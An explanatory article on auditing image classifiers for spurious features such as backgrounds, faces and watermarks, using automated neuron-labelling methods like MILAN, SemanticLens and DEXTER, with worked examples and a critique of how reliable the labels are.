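# Auditing image classifiers for spurious features with automated neuron labels

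## Spurious features, neurons and automated labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one class for it from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "train". Developers train a neural network to do this by showing it many pictures with the correct answers and adjusting its numerical weights until its output matches. This procedure favours any pattern that accompanies the correct answer, even one unrelated to the object, so a classifier can score well for the wrong reasons. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a model that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy by relying mainly on a source tag that happened to appear with them. The test accuracy did not reveal this reliance. A neural network for the same task also had excellent test accuracy, but a heatmap of the pixels that most affected its output highlighted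 the horse and its rider.

In a label-based audit, software describes in words what each component of the network responds to, and an auditor searches the descriptions for features that should not affect the classification. The main alternative is behavioural testing, in which the auditor changes or selects the input images and measures only the output.

### From an image to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, each with many channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of its input and produces a map of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A channel is also called a neuron (or unit), and the numbers in its map are its activations. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to colours and edges, and some in later layers respond to parts of objects or to whole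 objects.

At the end the network typically averages each remaining map into one number per neuron, and the final layer turns these numbers into one score per class. Writing a_j for the activation of neuron j and w_cj for its weight towards class c, the score is

score(c) = b_c + Σ_j w_cj · a_j

where b_c is a constant for the class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, "waterbird" and "landbird", and its waterbird score minus its landbird score is 2 × webbed feet + 3 × open water − 3 × trees, where each feature is the activation of one neuron and the weights are invented. A gull over the sea activates the first two neurons at strength 1, which gives 2 + 3 = 5, so the classifier labels it "waterbird". The same gull in front of a forest gives 2 − 3 = −1 and is labelled "landbird", even though the webbed-feet neuron is just as active. Kirichenko,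 Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a similar additive pattern in a real bird classifier, whose scores for a whole picture were close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone.

### Spurious features and the accuracy that hides them

The webbed feet are a core feature, part of the object itself, while the water is a spurious feature that goes with the class in the training data but does not define it. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026), formally defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class y and an attribute a that is "non-predictive" of y, where the same attribute can occur with more than one class. Here "non-predictive" means that the association does not hold when the scene changes, though the attribute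 may predict the class very well in the training images. The survey's example is a classifier that has learned to associate cows with green grass and is then shown a cow in the desert.

Networks seem to pick up simple spurious features readily. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give one reason that applies to a linear classifier on a network's activations, such as its final layer. Standard training searches for small weights that separate the classes. A small weight is enough along a direction where the activations vary a lot, so the classifier leans towards features with large variation even when others separate the classes more reliably. The background of an image, which can fill most of the picture, may well be such a feature.

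The bird classifier is a standard test case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Each combination of class and spurious feature, here bird type and background, is a group, so there are four. Kirichenko and colleagues give the group sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, but seem to assign them to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues report that the 56 images are the waterbirds on land, so the 95% split implies 1,057 waterbirds on water, 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water.

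| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.5% (illustrative) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80.0% (illustrative) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95.0% (illustrative) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60.0% (measured worst group) |
| All, weighted by share | 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% (measured) |

The 97.3% and the 60.0% are what Sagawa and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, after standard training. The other three accuracies are made up so that the weighted average comes out right, and placing the 60.0% in the smallest group is an assumption too. In symbols, if α_g is the share of group g and acc_g the accuracy on it, then

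average accuracy = Σ_g α_g · acc_g
worst-group accuracy = min_g acc_g

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right on the 4,555 images where bird and background agree and wrong on the other 240, for an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues got close to this with a real network. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

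Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still failed on new images of waterbirds on land.

Ordinary test sets do not help much, because developers usually make them by setting aside a random part of the same collection. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so average accuracy overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere. In a test set of 1,000 images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, about 12 would show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues could measure accuracy on the small groups properly only because they made the images themselves. They put half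 of each kind of test bird on each background, then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to calculate the average.

A classifier with low worst-group accuracy can still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on their own version of the dataset, with the same 95% correlation, and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they tested the same classifier on the birds against a plain grey background, this rose to 93.7%. Even a classifier trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned both bird and background features, but their final layers weighted the background too heavily. This is encouraging for an auditor because it suggests that useful features would remain if the background neurons were removed.

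According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of the species that the dataset labels "waterbird" are really landbirds, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

The larger problem with worst-group accuracy is that somebody has to define the groups. To compute it for the bird classifier, one must already suspect the background and know which background each test image has. Delzer and Bender stress that such group labels are rarely available in practice. In one of their examples, a classifier for smiling faces, every image has a watermark in the corner, which is just bolder in most of the smiling ones. Few people would think to group test images by the transparency of a watermark. Neuron labels could help by pointing to a feature that nobody had thought to check.

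### How a neuron gets a label

Early labelling software chose each label from a fixed list of objects, parts and materials, so it could not name anything else. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) replaced the list with free text. Its procedure, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), bases each description on the images that activate the neuron most.

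It first runs a large set of images through the classifier and keeps the 15 that activate the neuron most. In each image, a mask highlights the region where the activation exceeds a threshold, which Hernandez and colleagues set at the 99th percentile of that neuron's activations. The 15 images with their masks are the neuron's exemplar set, E. The masks are important for finding spurious features. A neuron in the bird classifier might have 15 pictures of ducks and gulls as its exemplars, and without masks "water birds" would be a fair description. But if the masks highlight the waves and not the birds, the neuron responds to water.

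A captioning model then estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person looking at E would write the description d. First, an existing image network turns each of the 15 pictures into a list of numbers. These numbers come from several layers of the network, so that they capture both textures and whole scenes, and the mask is used to give the highlighted region most of the weight. A second network then writes the description word by word from the 15 lists, changing how much weight it gives each picture as it writes.

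Hernandez and colleagues collected their own training descriptions, because ordinary photo captions describe one whole scene and not what several regions have in common. They took the exemplar sets of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision networks and had three crowd workers describe each set in one sentence that summarised everything inside the highlighted regions. This gave them about 60,000 descriptions. They trained another model on the text alone to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would write the description d regardless of which neuron they were describing.

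MILAN then chooses the description that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the exemplars. The second favours descriptions that are rare in general, because log p(d) is negative and subtracting it adds a bonus that grows as d becomes less common. Without this bonus, the highest-scoring description would often be a vague one that fits many other neurons equally well. The constant λ scales the bonus. The following example illustrates the bonus with invented probabilities for the water neuron and natural logarithms.

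| Description d | p(d \| E) | p(d) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.06 | 0.03 | **−2.81** | −2.11 | 0.69 |
| "water behind birds" | 0.035 | 0.0005 | −3.35 | **−1.83** | 4.25 |
| "water shore bird water" | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | −7.82 | −5.06 | **5.99** |

With λ = 0 the procedure is plain captioning, and the vague answer scores highest. With λ = 1 the formula is the pointwise mutual information between description and exemplars, which gives MILAN its name, and the garbled answer scores highest because hardly anybody would write it. Hernandez and colleagues found in practice that with λ = 1 the second term penalizes even common words such as "the", and the descriptions stop reading like English. They used λ = 0.2 in all their experiments. They explain why λ has to be below 1 but not why they chose 0.2, so that value is best read as a working setting. As a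 second guard against nonsense, MILAN applies the formula only to a shortlist of 50 descriptions to which the captioning model assigns high probability.

The second term does seem to improve the labels, though more for some networks than others. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's labels with human descriptions for networks left out of its training, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, agreement rose from .27 with plain captioning to .35 with the full formula. For a ResNet trained on pictures of places, it rose only from .30 to .31.

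Two other families of methods produce labels from the same starting point. One uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a single vector space, to choose the phrase from a candidate list that lies closest to the neuron's exemplars. The other uses an agent, a language model with software tools, which makes or edits test images, measures how the neuron's activation changes and revises its description accordingly.

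All of them run into neurons that no single label fits. The project page of Hernandez and colleagues shows one for which the most strongly activating images contain birds and poles. A neuron that responds to two or more unrelated things is polysemantic, and deleting it to stop the classifier from depending on one of them may make it worse at recognizing something else. Some researchers therefore label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

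### The steps of an audit

With labels in hand, an audit of the bird classifier would go as follows.

1. Search the labels for features that should not decide the class. Here the auditor would look for words such as "water", "waves", "trees" and "forest"; Hernandez and colleagues searched for words about faces in one audit and for words about written text in another.
2. Check the labels that come up. Somebody has to look at the exemplars, and preferably at other images too, to see whether the "water" neuron responds to water or to, say, anything blue.
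3. Measure whether the classifier uses the neuron. A network can contain a water neuron to which the final layer gives almost no weight. The auditor can set its activation to zero, which is called ablation, and see how the output changes, or compute a relevance score, an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to one prediction.
4. Edit the classifier, either by ablating the suspect neurons for good or by refitting the final layer so that it bypasses them.
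5. Test again, on a conflict test set, in which the spurious feature no longer goes with the right class. For the bird classifier that means plenty of gulls in forests and woodpeckers at sea, with a separate accuracy for each of the four groups, because an edit that rescues the waterbirds on land may cost accuracy on the landbirds.

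## Searching the labels for faces, demographic attributes and watermarks

The simplest way to search neuron labels is by keyword. An auditor then has to inspect only the few neurons that match, out of perhaps thousands. Hernandez and colleagues searched this way for face neurons in classifiers trained on images with blurred faces.

### Face neurons in networks trained on blurred faces

The images came from ImageNet. Only three of its 1,000 standard classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in pictures of chairs, dogs and beer bottles. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a face detector over all 1.43 million images, had crowd workers correct the results, and found at least one face in 17% of the images. They then blurred the faces and trained standard networks on the blurred images.

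Yang and colleagues blurred faces to protect privacy, since many of the people in ImageNet may not know that they are in it, and anyone with a copy of the dataset can look at them. They stress that blurring gives no formal guarantee, because height or clothing can still identify a person. They did not try to stop networks from learning what a face looks like, and were pleased that networks first trained on blurred images did about as well as others when retrained to recognise smiles and eyeglasses in headshots. Face neurons in these networks would therefore not mean that the blurring had failed, but they would suggest that removing a feature from the training images may not keep it out of a network.

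In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues compared 12 networks trained on the blurred images with their counterparts trained on ordinary ImageNet. MILAN labelled the same subset of convolutional neurons in both versions of each network. The researchers then inspected by hand every neuron whose label contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", using exemplar sets that contained only unblurred images. They counted 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142, a third fewer, in those trained on blurred images.

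The inspection by hand was necessary because the search words also match labels for other things. The sample labels that Hernandez and colleagues print include "Dog noses" and "Faces of things". A person had described the neuron with the second label as "heads and balloons".

It isn't clear why the blurred networks have face neurons. One possible reason is that some faces escaped the blurring. When Yang and colleagues checked 500 images from the ten classes with the most detected faces, they found 19 faces that the crowd workers had missed. Another is that animal faces mostly stayed sharp. A third is that a blurred head still has hair, ears and an outline, and a neuron that learned to detect these would probably respond to a sharp face too. In that case, "face neuron" would correctly describe how the neuron behaves on the audit's unblurred images, but the network would never have learned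 the features of the face itself.

### Missed neurons, unused neurons and apparent preferences

We can't tell from these counts how many face neurons the search missed. The drop from 213 to 142 reflects a proportional drop in the number of face neurons only if the search found the same fraction of them in both sets of networks. If both sets had 300 face neurons, for example, the search would return these counts if it found 71% of them in the ordinary networks and about 47% in those trained on blurred images. This could happen if training on blurred images made face neurons less clear-cut, so that MILAN gave them vague labels more often.

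The search can miss a face neuron if its label is wrong or uses a word such as "people" or "hair", which are not among the five search words. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that a person described as "the crowd" and MILAN as "Athletes". An auditor could estimate the number of misses by inspecting a random sample of the neurons that did not match. If 3 of 300 sampled neurons responded to faces and 10,000 neurons did not match, the search would have missed an estimated 100 face neurons.

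The counts are also not evidence that any prediction depends on faces, because the audit did not include ablating the face neurons. There is some reason to suspect it, since faces appear with some classes much more often than with others. Yang and colleagues found faces in 59% of clothing images and 48% of musical instrument images, but in under 2% of bird images. A network could therefore use a face as evidence that an image shows an instrument such as a harmonica.

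However, when they tested 24 ordinary networks on blurred images, the share of images with the correct class among the five highest scores fell by only about 0.7 points on average, so most predictions evidently do not need a sharp face. An average can hide large losses in a few classes, as it did for the waterbirds on land, but even a large loss in one class can be hard to interpret. For example, networks trained and tested on blurred images lost almost nine points on masks and harmonicas, but faces cover a quarter or more of the area of these objects, so the blurring also removes part of the object.

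Hernandez and colleagues show two face neurons in the blurred networks whose exemplars suggest a stronger response to female faces in one case and Asian faces in the other. They note that neither neuron responds to these faces exclusively. These exemplars are weaker evidence than the counts. Suppose that half the faces in the image set are women's and that a neuron responds equally to all faces. Its 15 exemplars will still include 12 or more women about 1.8% of the time, so two or three of 142 such neurons would be expected to look selective by chance. The chance that any of the 142 would have 15 women out of 15 is only about 1 in 230. But a neuron whose exemplars were all women might still be responding to long hair or make-up. To find out, an auditor would have to measure its activation on faces balanced by gender, ethnicity and hairstyle.

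### Searching by similarity to a phrase

A keyword search can find only words that the labelling software produces, and MILAN has a small vocabulary. In tests that produced 51,585 labels, it used 1,002 different words, while the human descriptions used about 4,600. Its labels averaged 2.7 words. An auditor who searched them for "hijab" would probably find nothing, even if some neurons responded to hijabs.

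In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with a method called SemanticLens, which compares the query directly with the exemplars in CLIP's shared space for images and text.

1. Find the images that activate the neuron most, usually 30 for an ImageNet network. Crop each one to the region that caused the activation.
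2. Turn each cropped image into a CLIP vector and average the vectors. The average, v_k, represents neuron k.
3. Put the query into a few templates, such as "a ..." and "an image of a close up of ...", and average the CLIP vectors of the resulting phrases. This gives the query vector q. The same templates with nothing filled in give the vector of an empty prompt, q_0.
4. Rank the neurons by their score for the query:

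score_k(q) = cos(v_k, q) − cos(v_k, q_0)

Here cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|) is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The averaging in step 2 should bring out what the exemplars have in common. If a watermark neuron has 30 exemplars with unrelated backgrounds, the backgrounds shift the vectors in different directions, and averaging reduces this random variation by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Averaging does not remove a background that all the exemplars share, so the cropping matters here for the same reason as MILAN's masks.

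Step 4 subtracts the similarity to the empty prompt because some neurons' vectors lie fairly close to almost any text. The following example uses the bird classifier, the query "open water" and invented similarities.

| What the neuron responds to | Similarity to "open water" | Similarity to the empty prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.26 | 0.19 | **0.07** |
| Out-of-focus backgrounds | **0.27** | 0.26 | 0.01 |
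| Tree trunks | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The subtraction puts the wave neuron first instead of the neuron for out-of-focus backgrounds. The tree-trunk neuron has a negative score, which means its exemplars are closer to an empty prompt than to the query.

Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The closest matches for the query "person" included one neuron that they describe as encoding "hijab" and another as encoding "dark skin". The auditor did not have to think of either phrase in advance, because both neurons' exemplars lie close enough to "person" in CLIP's space. A search for "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and to other text laid over a picture. Dreyer and colleagues say that earlier researchers found such neurons more or less by chance. A similarity search lets an auditor look for them deliberately.

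A neuron for dark skin is not in itself a fault. A network that recognises people may well use different neurons for different groups, and Dreyer and colleagues accept this as a valid strategy. They are concerned about classifiers using such neurons for purposes other than recognising people, and they report that this one contributes to the class "steel drum". That class is also among the ten in which Yang and colleagues detected the most faces, so people appear in its images often enough that the classifier could have learned them as a spurious feature.

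Unlike a keyword search, a similarity search always returns a highest-scoring neuron, even if the network represents nothing related to the query. The auditor therefore needs to set a minimum score and inspect the exemplars of any neuron that exceeds it. If no neuron does, the network may still represent the concept. In the same ResNet50, no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which Dreyer and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the network had not learned these breeds. But it could also represent a breed through several neurons together, such as one for reddish fur and one for a white face, none of which would match the breed's name on its own.

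### Neurons that match no query

Both kinds of search depend on the auditor suspecting the right thing. The auditor can instead list everything they expect the classifier to use, match the neurons to that list and examine the neurons left over.

Dreyer and colleagues did this for the ImageNet class "ox". They used relevance scores to discard neurons that contributed almost nothing to this class, and listed more than 50 phrases that one might associate with an ox. The list covered body parts, colours and textures, breeds, work such as ploughing and pulling carts, landscapes such as savannahs, and festivals and mythology. The researchers labelled each remaining neuron with its highest-scoring phrase if the score was at least 0.01, and with a question mark otherwise.

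They then inspected the exemplars of the neurons with question marks. One neuron responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks. All three appear with oxen in the dataset, where farmers use the animals to plough, palm trees stand in the background and some pictures have a watermark. None of the three was on the list, since someone asked what an ox looks like is unlikely to mention things like watermarks.

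Each of these neurons was also highly relevant for other classes. The neuron for Indian people contributed to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", the palm-tree neuron to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks", and the watermark neuron to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". Some of these links are predictable, such as palm trees with swimming trunks, but few people would have thought to test whether watermarks affect the terrier class.

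A neuron can go unmatched for reasons unrelated to spurious features. It may be polysemantic, in which case its average vector falls between two meanings. If half of its exemplars pointed in one direction in CLIP's space and the other half in a perpendicular direction, the cosine similarity between the average and either direction would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, instead of 1. Scores near the threshold could easily drop below it. A neuron may also respond to something abstract that the list doesn't name. In VGG-16, an older network, Dreyer and colleagues found many neurons of both kinds, including one for a grey or silvery texture. The number of neurons to inspect therefore depends heavily on the network, and it makes sense to start with the unmatched neurons that have the highest relevance scores.

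### Choosing the queries

A list of queries reflects what its author already knows. Dreyer and colleagues also compiled a general list of several hundred phrases for labelling ImageNet networks. The list includes "chinese text", a spurious feature researchers already knew about in ImageNet, but omits "watermark". Its terms for people include "human", "man", "woman" and "baby" but no ethnic group.

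Making the list longer helps only partly, because each neuron is labelled with its best-matching phrase, and every extra phrase adds a chance of a false match. Suppose that each irrelevant phrase has a 1% chance of passing the threshold for a given neuron, independently of the others. With 56 phrases, the neuron has a 43% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99^56). With 500 phrases, the chance is over 99%. A falsely matched neuron no longer has a question mark, so nobody inspects it. The ox list contained "Branches", and with slightly different scores the palm-tree neuron might have received that label and looked harmless. A higher threshold reduces this risk but leaves more neurons to inspect. Dreyer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.025 for the general list.

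It is probably better to start with a short list, inspect what is left over and add what turns up. The list that Dreyer and colleagues later used to audit the class "ox" contains "indian person", "palm tree" and "copyright watermark". Software can use these additions to flag similar neurons in another network automatically, but somebody had to look at the exemplars first to find them.

Auditors can also draw queries from the training pictures. The face counts by Yang and colleagues suggest that an auditor should search for people when checking classes of clothes and musical instruments, but that this matters less for birds and insects. If a feature is hard to describe, the auditor can use a picture as the query, since CLIP accepts both text and images.

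The results also depend on the CLIP model. Dreyer and colleagues warn that their method works less well if CLIP has learned little about the relevant kind of image or is biased. For a skin-cancer classifier, they switched to a version trained on skin lesions. CLIP's biases seem especially likely to affect queries about demographic attributes. If CLIP associates a nationality with certain clothes, a neuron that responds to the clothes may score highly for the nationality.

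### Choosing the images

Searching the labels can't reveal a neuron's response to something that isn't in the image set, so Hernandez and colleagues had to use images with unblurred faces. With blurred ones, the exemplars of a face neuron would have shown blurred heads or perhaps dogs, and neither MILAN nor a person would have been likely to label it "face".

Rare features are a problem even when the set contains them. Dreyer and colleagues took their exemplars from a set of 50,000 ImageNet test images. If a watermark appears in one image out of 5,000, only 10 of these contain it. A neuron that responds only to the watermark would still get 30 exemplars, so the other 20 would be images that happened to activate it weakly, and the average vector would mostly represent those. The 1.28 million training images would include about 256 with the watermark, more than enough to fill the exemplar set.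 The network also picked up its spurious features from the training images, and some of those features may be missing from a test set collected elsewhere.

An auditor with a small image set can use fewer exemplars per neuron. For the skin-cancer classifier, which had only 2,533 test images, Dreyer and colleagues used 20 per neuron. They checked that, on average, the twentieth image still produced more than 40% of the neuron's maximum activation. This check is useful for any image set, because a steep drop in activation among the exemplars suggests that the set has too few pictures of whatever the neuron responds to.

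## Checking whether the labels name the right features

An auditor may overlook a neuron that responds to a spurious feature if a wrong label makes it sound harmless. A wrong label can also make a neuron for a core feature look suspicious, leading the auditor to waste time on it or even delete it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It appears to rely on a neuron for lung opacity, but the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings, so an auditor who trusted the label would mistake a spurious feature for medical evidence.

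### Label errors and what they cost

The most obvious error is a wrong name. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that MILAN labeled "Noodle dishes", although its exemplars include brass instruments and a person described it as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". For a neuron in another network, MILAN labeled brass instruments as flutes. The flute error would do little harm in an audit, because "flutes" is close to a query such as "musical instrument", but a search for instruments would miss the neuron labeled "Noodle dishes".

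A label can also be too narrow. Hernandez and colleagues print randomly chosen examples, including a neuron that a person described as "green animals and plants" and MILAN labeled "Grass". An auditor of a cow classifier would probably flag this neuron as a background feature, although it also responds to some animals.

Errors are harder to notice when the name is vague. MILAN described a neuron for sea life as "Similar color patterns", which matches hardly any query and looks harmless in a list. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this kind of error to concepts missing from MILAN's training descriptions. Those descriptions are of neurons in networks trained on everyday photographs, so missing concepts are a concern for specialised classifiers, such as those for medical images.

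Sometimes the label describes the surroundings of the active region. For example, MILAN labelled the neuron for crowds "Athletes". In a sports classifier, the athletes would be a core feature and the crowd a spurious one, so the label would lead the auditor to mistake a spurious feature for a core one. Masks reduce this risk but do not remove it, since MILAN still gives some weight to the rest of the picture. A mask can also cover two things. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, show a heatmap that highlights both a cougar and some wires. To find out which one the neuron responded to, they altered the picture to increase the neuron's activation, and the changes suggested it was the wires.

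Cropping the exemplars more tightly may replace some context errors with vague labels. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tested Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), in which one model captions cropped images and a language model summarises the captions. DnD produced overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures". The researchers suspect that the crops were often too hard to interpret.

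A correct label for a polysemantic neuron can still omit an important feature that the neuron responds to. For example, MILAN's label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. An auditor of a dog classifier would read that label, conclude that the neuron detects a core feature, and not check it further. Even a label that names both features needs careful interpretation. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that responds to animals and vehicles, pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, and got the prediction "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" class is an amphibious vehicle, so this is weak evidence that the neuron leads the classifier to confuse vehicles with animals, although they present it as a vehicle triggering an animal class.

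Finally, most labels come only from the images that activate a neuron most strongly. One simulation by Yan and colleagues shows how little these images may reveal. They count a neuron as active on the 5% of images where its activation is highest, and simulate one that is active on 90% of the images containing a feature that occurs in 0.1% of all images. In a set of 50,000 images, this neuron would be active on 2,500, but only 45 of these would show the feature. If those 45 produced the strongest activations, the label would be based only on images with the feature, and would describe less than 2% of the images that activate the neuron. The label would omit the feature altogether if they produced middling activations.

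### How well MILAN agrees with people

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's labels with human descriptions and also measured how well the human annotators agreed with each other. The table gives both results in BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, along with scores for Network Dissection, an older method that picks a single word from a fixed list.

| Network and training images | MILAN and people | Network Dissection and people | People and each other |
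|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | .38 | .24 | .25 |
| AlexNet, places | .37 | .21 | .27 |
| ResNet, objects | .35 | .25 | .21 |
| ResNet, places | .31 | .22 | .17 |

Even Network Dissection, with its one-word labels, scores about as well as the human annotators, which suggests that the columns are not directly comparable, even though they use the same measure. MILAN's higher score therefore may not mean that it agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

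People often describe the same neuron correctly in very different words. Three annotators described one neuron as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three descriptions could fit the exemplars, but they share few words, which lowers the agreement score. A model trained on thousands of such descriptions learns to produce typical ones. MILAN's labels are also shorter than people's descriptions, which average 4.5 words, so they have less room for unusual details. Its labels can therefore be closer to each person's description than those descriptions are to each other, without being more accurate.

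The scores also depend on how the three human descriptions are used. Suppose that the similarity between any two descriptions averages .22, with a standard deviation of .12, and that MILAN is no better than a typical person. If each MILAN label were scored only against the most similar of the three human descriptions, MILAN's average score would be about .32, assuming the similarities are independent and normally distributed. This scoring method alone could produce most of MILAN's apparent advantage. A fair comparison would set aside one annotator at a time and score both that person's description and MILAN's against the remaining two.

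BERTScore may also be poor at separating good labels from bad ones. *Quantitative Evaluations*, a web page about DnD, compares DnD with MILAN on the final-layer neurons of a ResNet-50, where the right label is the name of the class. DnD's labels scored 0.18 higher than MILAN's on one measure of similarity to the class names, but only 0.008 higher on BERTScore. Part of this difference may come from the two measures having different scales.

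Hernandez and colleagues describe their comparison mainly as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that the labels are reliable. It is good evidence that MILAN improves on earlier methods, but an auditor needs to know how many spurious neurons get a recognisable label and how many other neurons get a suspicious one. An auditor cannot work out either number from a BERTScore of .35.

### Features that people have judged

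A more relevant test is whether a label leads an auditor to judge a feature correctly. This requires a set of neurons that people have already judged as core or spurious, which Singla and Feizi provide.

They started with a ResNet-50 that had learned to withstand small adversarial changes to its input images. The neurons of such robust networks tend to be easier to interpret. The layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by importance. They took the training images that the network assigned to class c, averaged each neuron's activation over these images, and multiplied the average by the neuron's weight towards the class:

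importance(c, j) = w_cj · mean(a_j)

They kept the five neurons with the highest importance for each class. This selects neurons that contribute a lot on average, whether or not they cause mistakes, so it can find spurious features that a search of the errors would miss. But it can miss features that matter in only a few images. If a watermark adds 10 to the class score but appears in 2% of the class's images, its average contribution is 0.2, and its neuron may not be in the top five.

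Five crowd workers then judged each neuron. They saw the five images of the class that most activated the neuron, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the images altered to increase the activation. They also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary pictures of the object. The workers decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave reasons. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious. For example, fingers were a spurious feature for the class "band aid".

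The study covered 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron, drawn from 232 ImageNet classes. The workers judged 160 of these pairs (14%) to be spurious, and 93 classes (40%) had at least one spurious pair. These shares may not hold for all of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which several networks had especially high or low accuracy.

Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgements held for more than five images. For each pair, they took the 65 images in the class that activated the neuron most, and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. The highlighted feature was the same in 95% of cases. This makes the judgements fairly trustworthy for strong activations, but it doesn't show what the neuron does on the other 95% of the class's images.

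The features also affect accuracy in ordinary networks. Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. For the class "drake", noise on any spurious feature lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5%.

Salient ImageNet has two gaps as a test for labels. The workers' main answer puts a feature in a category instead of naming it, so it cannot show whether "fingers" or "hand" is the better label. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may not work for features without a clear location in the picture, such as gender or race, which limits its use for checking the demographic labels that an auditor might care about most.

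### DEXTER: finding words that activate a class

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) used Salient ImageNet to test a method that needs no training images. The method searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier responds to.

1. A language model fills the gaps in a template such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...".
2. An image generator turns the sentence into a picture.
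3. The classifier processes the picture, and DEXTER measures the activation of the chosen neuron or class.
4. DEXTER adjusts the input that steers the language model, so that its next words produce a higher activation, and repeats the process.

For a written report on a class, one more model captions 50 of the resulting pictures, and another summarises the captions and assesses whether the class looks biased.

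Carnemolla and colleagues took all 15 classes in Salient ImageNet whose five features the workers had all judged spurious, and 15 random classes with only core features. For each class, they generated 100 pictures from DEXTER's words and counted how many the classifier assigned to the class. The average was 63.0 for the spurious classes and 87.9 for the core classes. These scores measure whether the words produce pictures that the classifier recognises, not the accuracy of the labels. A good description of a tiger would score highly even if it revealed nothing new.

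A comparison with prompts containing only the class name is more informative. Those prompts averaged 43.1 for the spurious classes and 86.4 for the core classes, so DEXTER's words added about 20 points for the spurious classes but only 1.5 for the core classes. This is the expected result if the classifier needs more than the object itself to recognise the spurious classes, and DEXTER supplies some of what is missing.

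Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the features named in the written reports affect the classifier. They extracted visual cues from each report, added them to the plain prompt, and counted again. The average over all 30 classes rose from 64.7 to 81.1, an increase with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 points. Twenty classes improved, and seven already had a perfect score. Three got worse, most clearly "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing lowered the score from 85 to 68.

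Spurious features may not explain all of this increase. The prompt "a picture of a puck" produced no pictures that the classifier recognised, while adding ice hockey and players raised the score to 79. The classifier may well rely on the players and the ice, but "puck" alone is ambiguous, and the extra words may simply have helped the image generator draw the right object. "Space bar" is also ambiguous, since the generator could easily draw a bar in space. To separate the two explanations, one could keep only the pictures in which a person can see the object.

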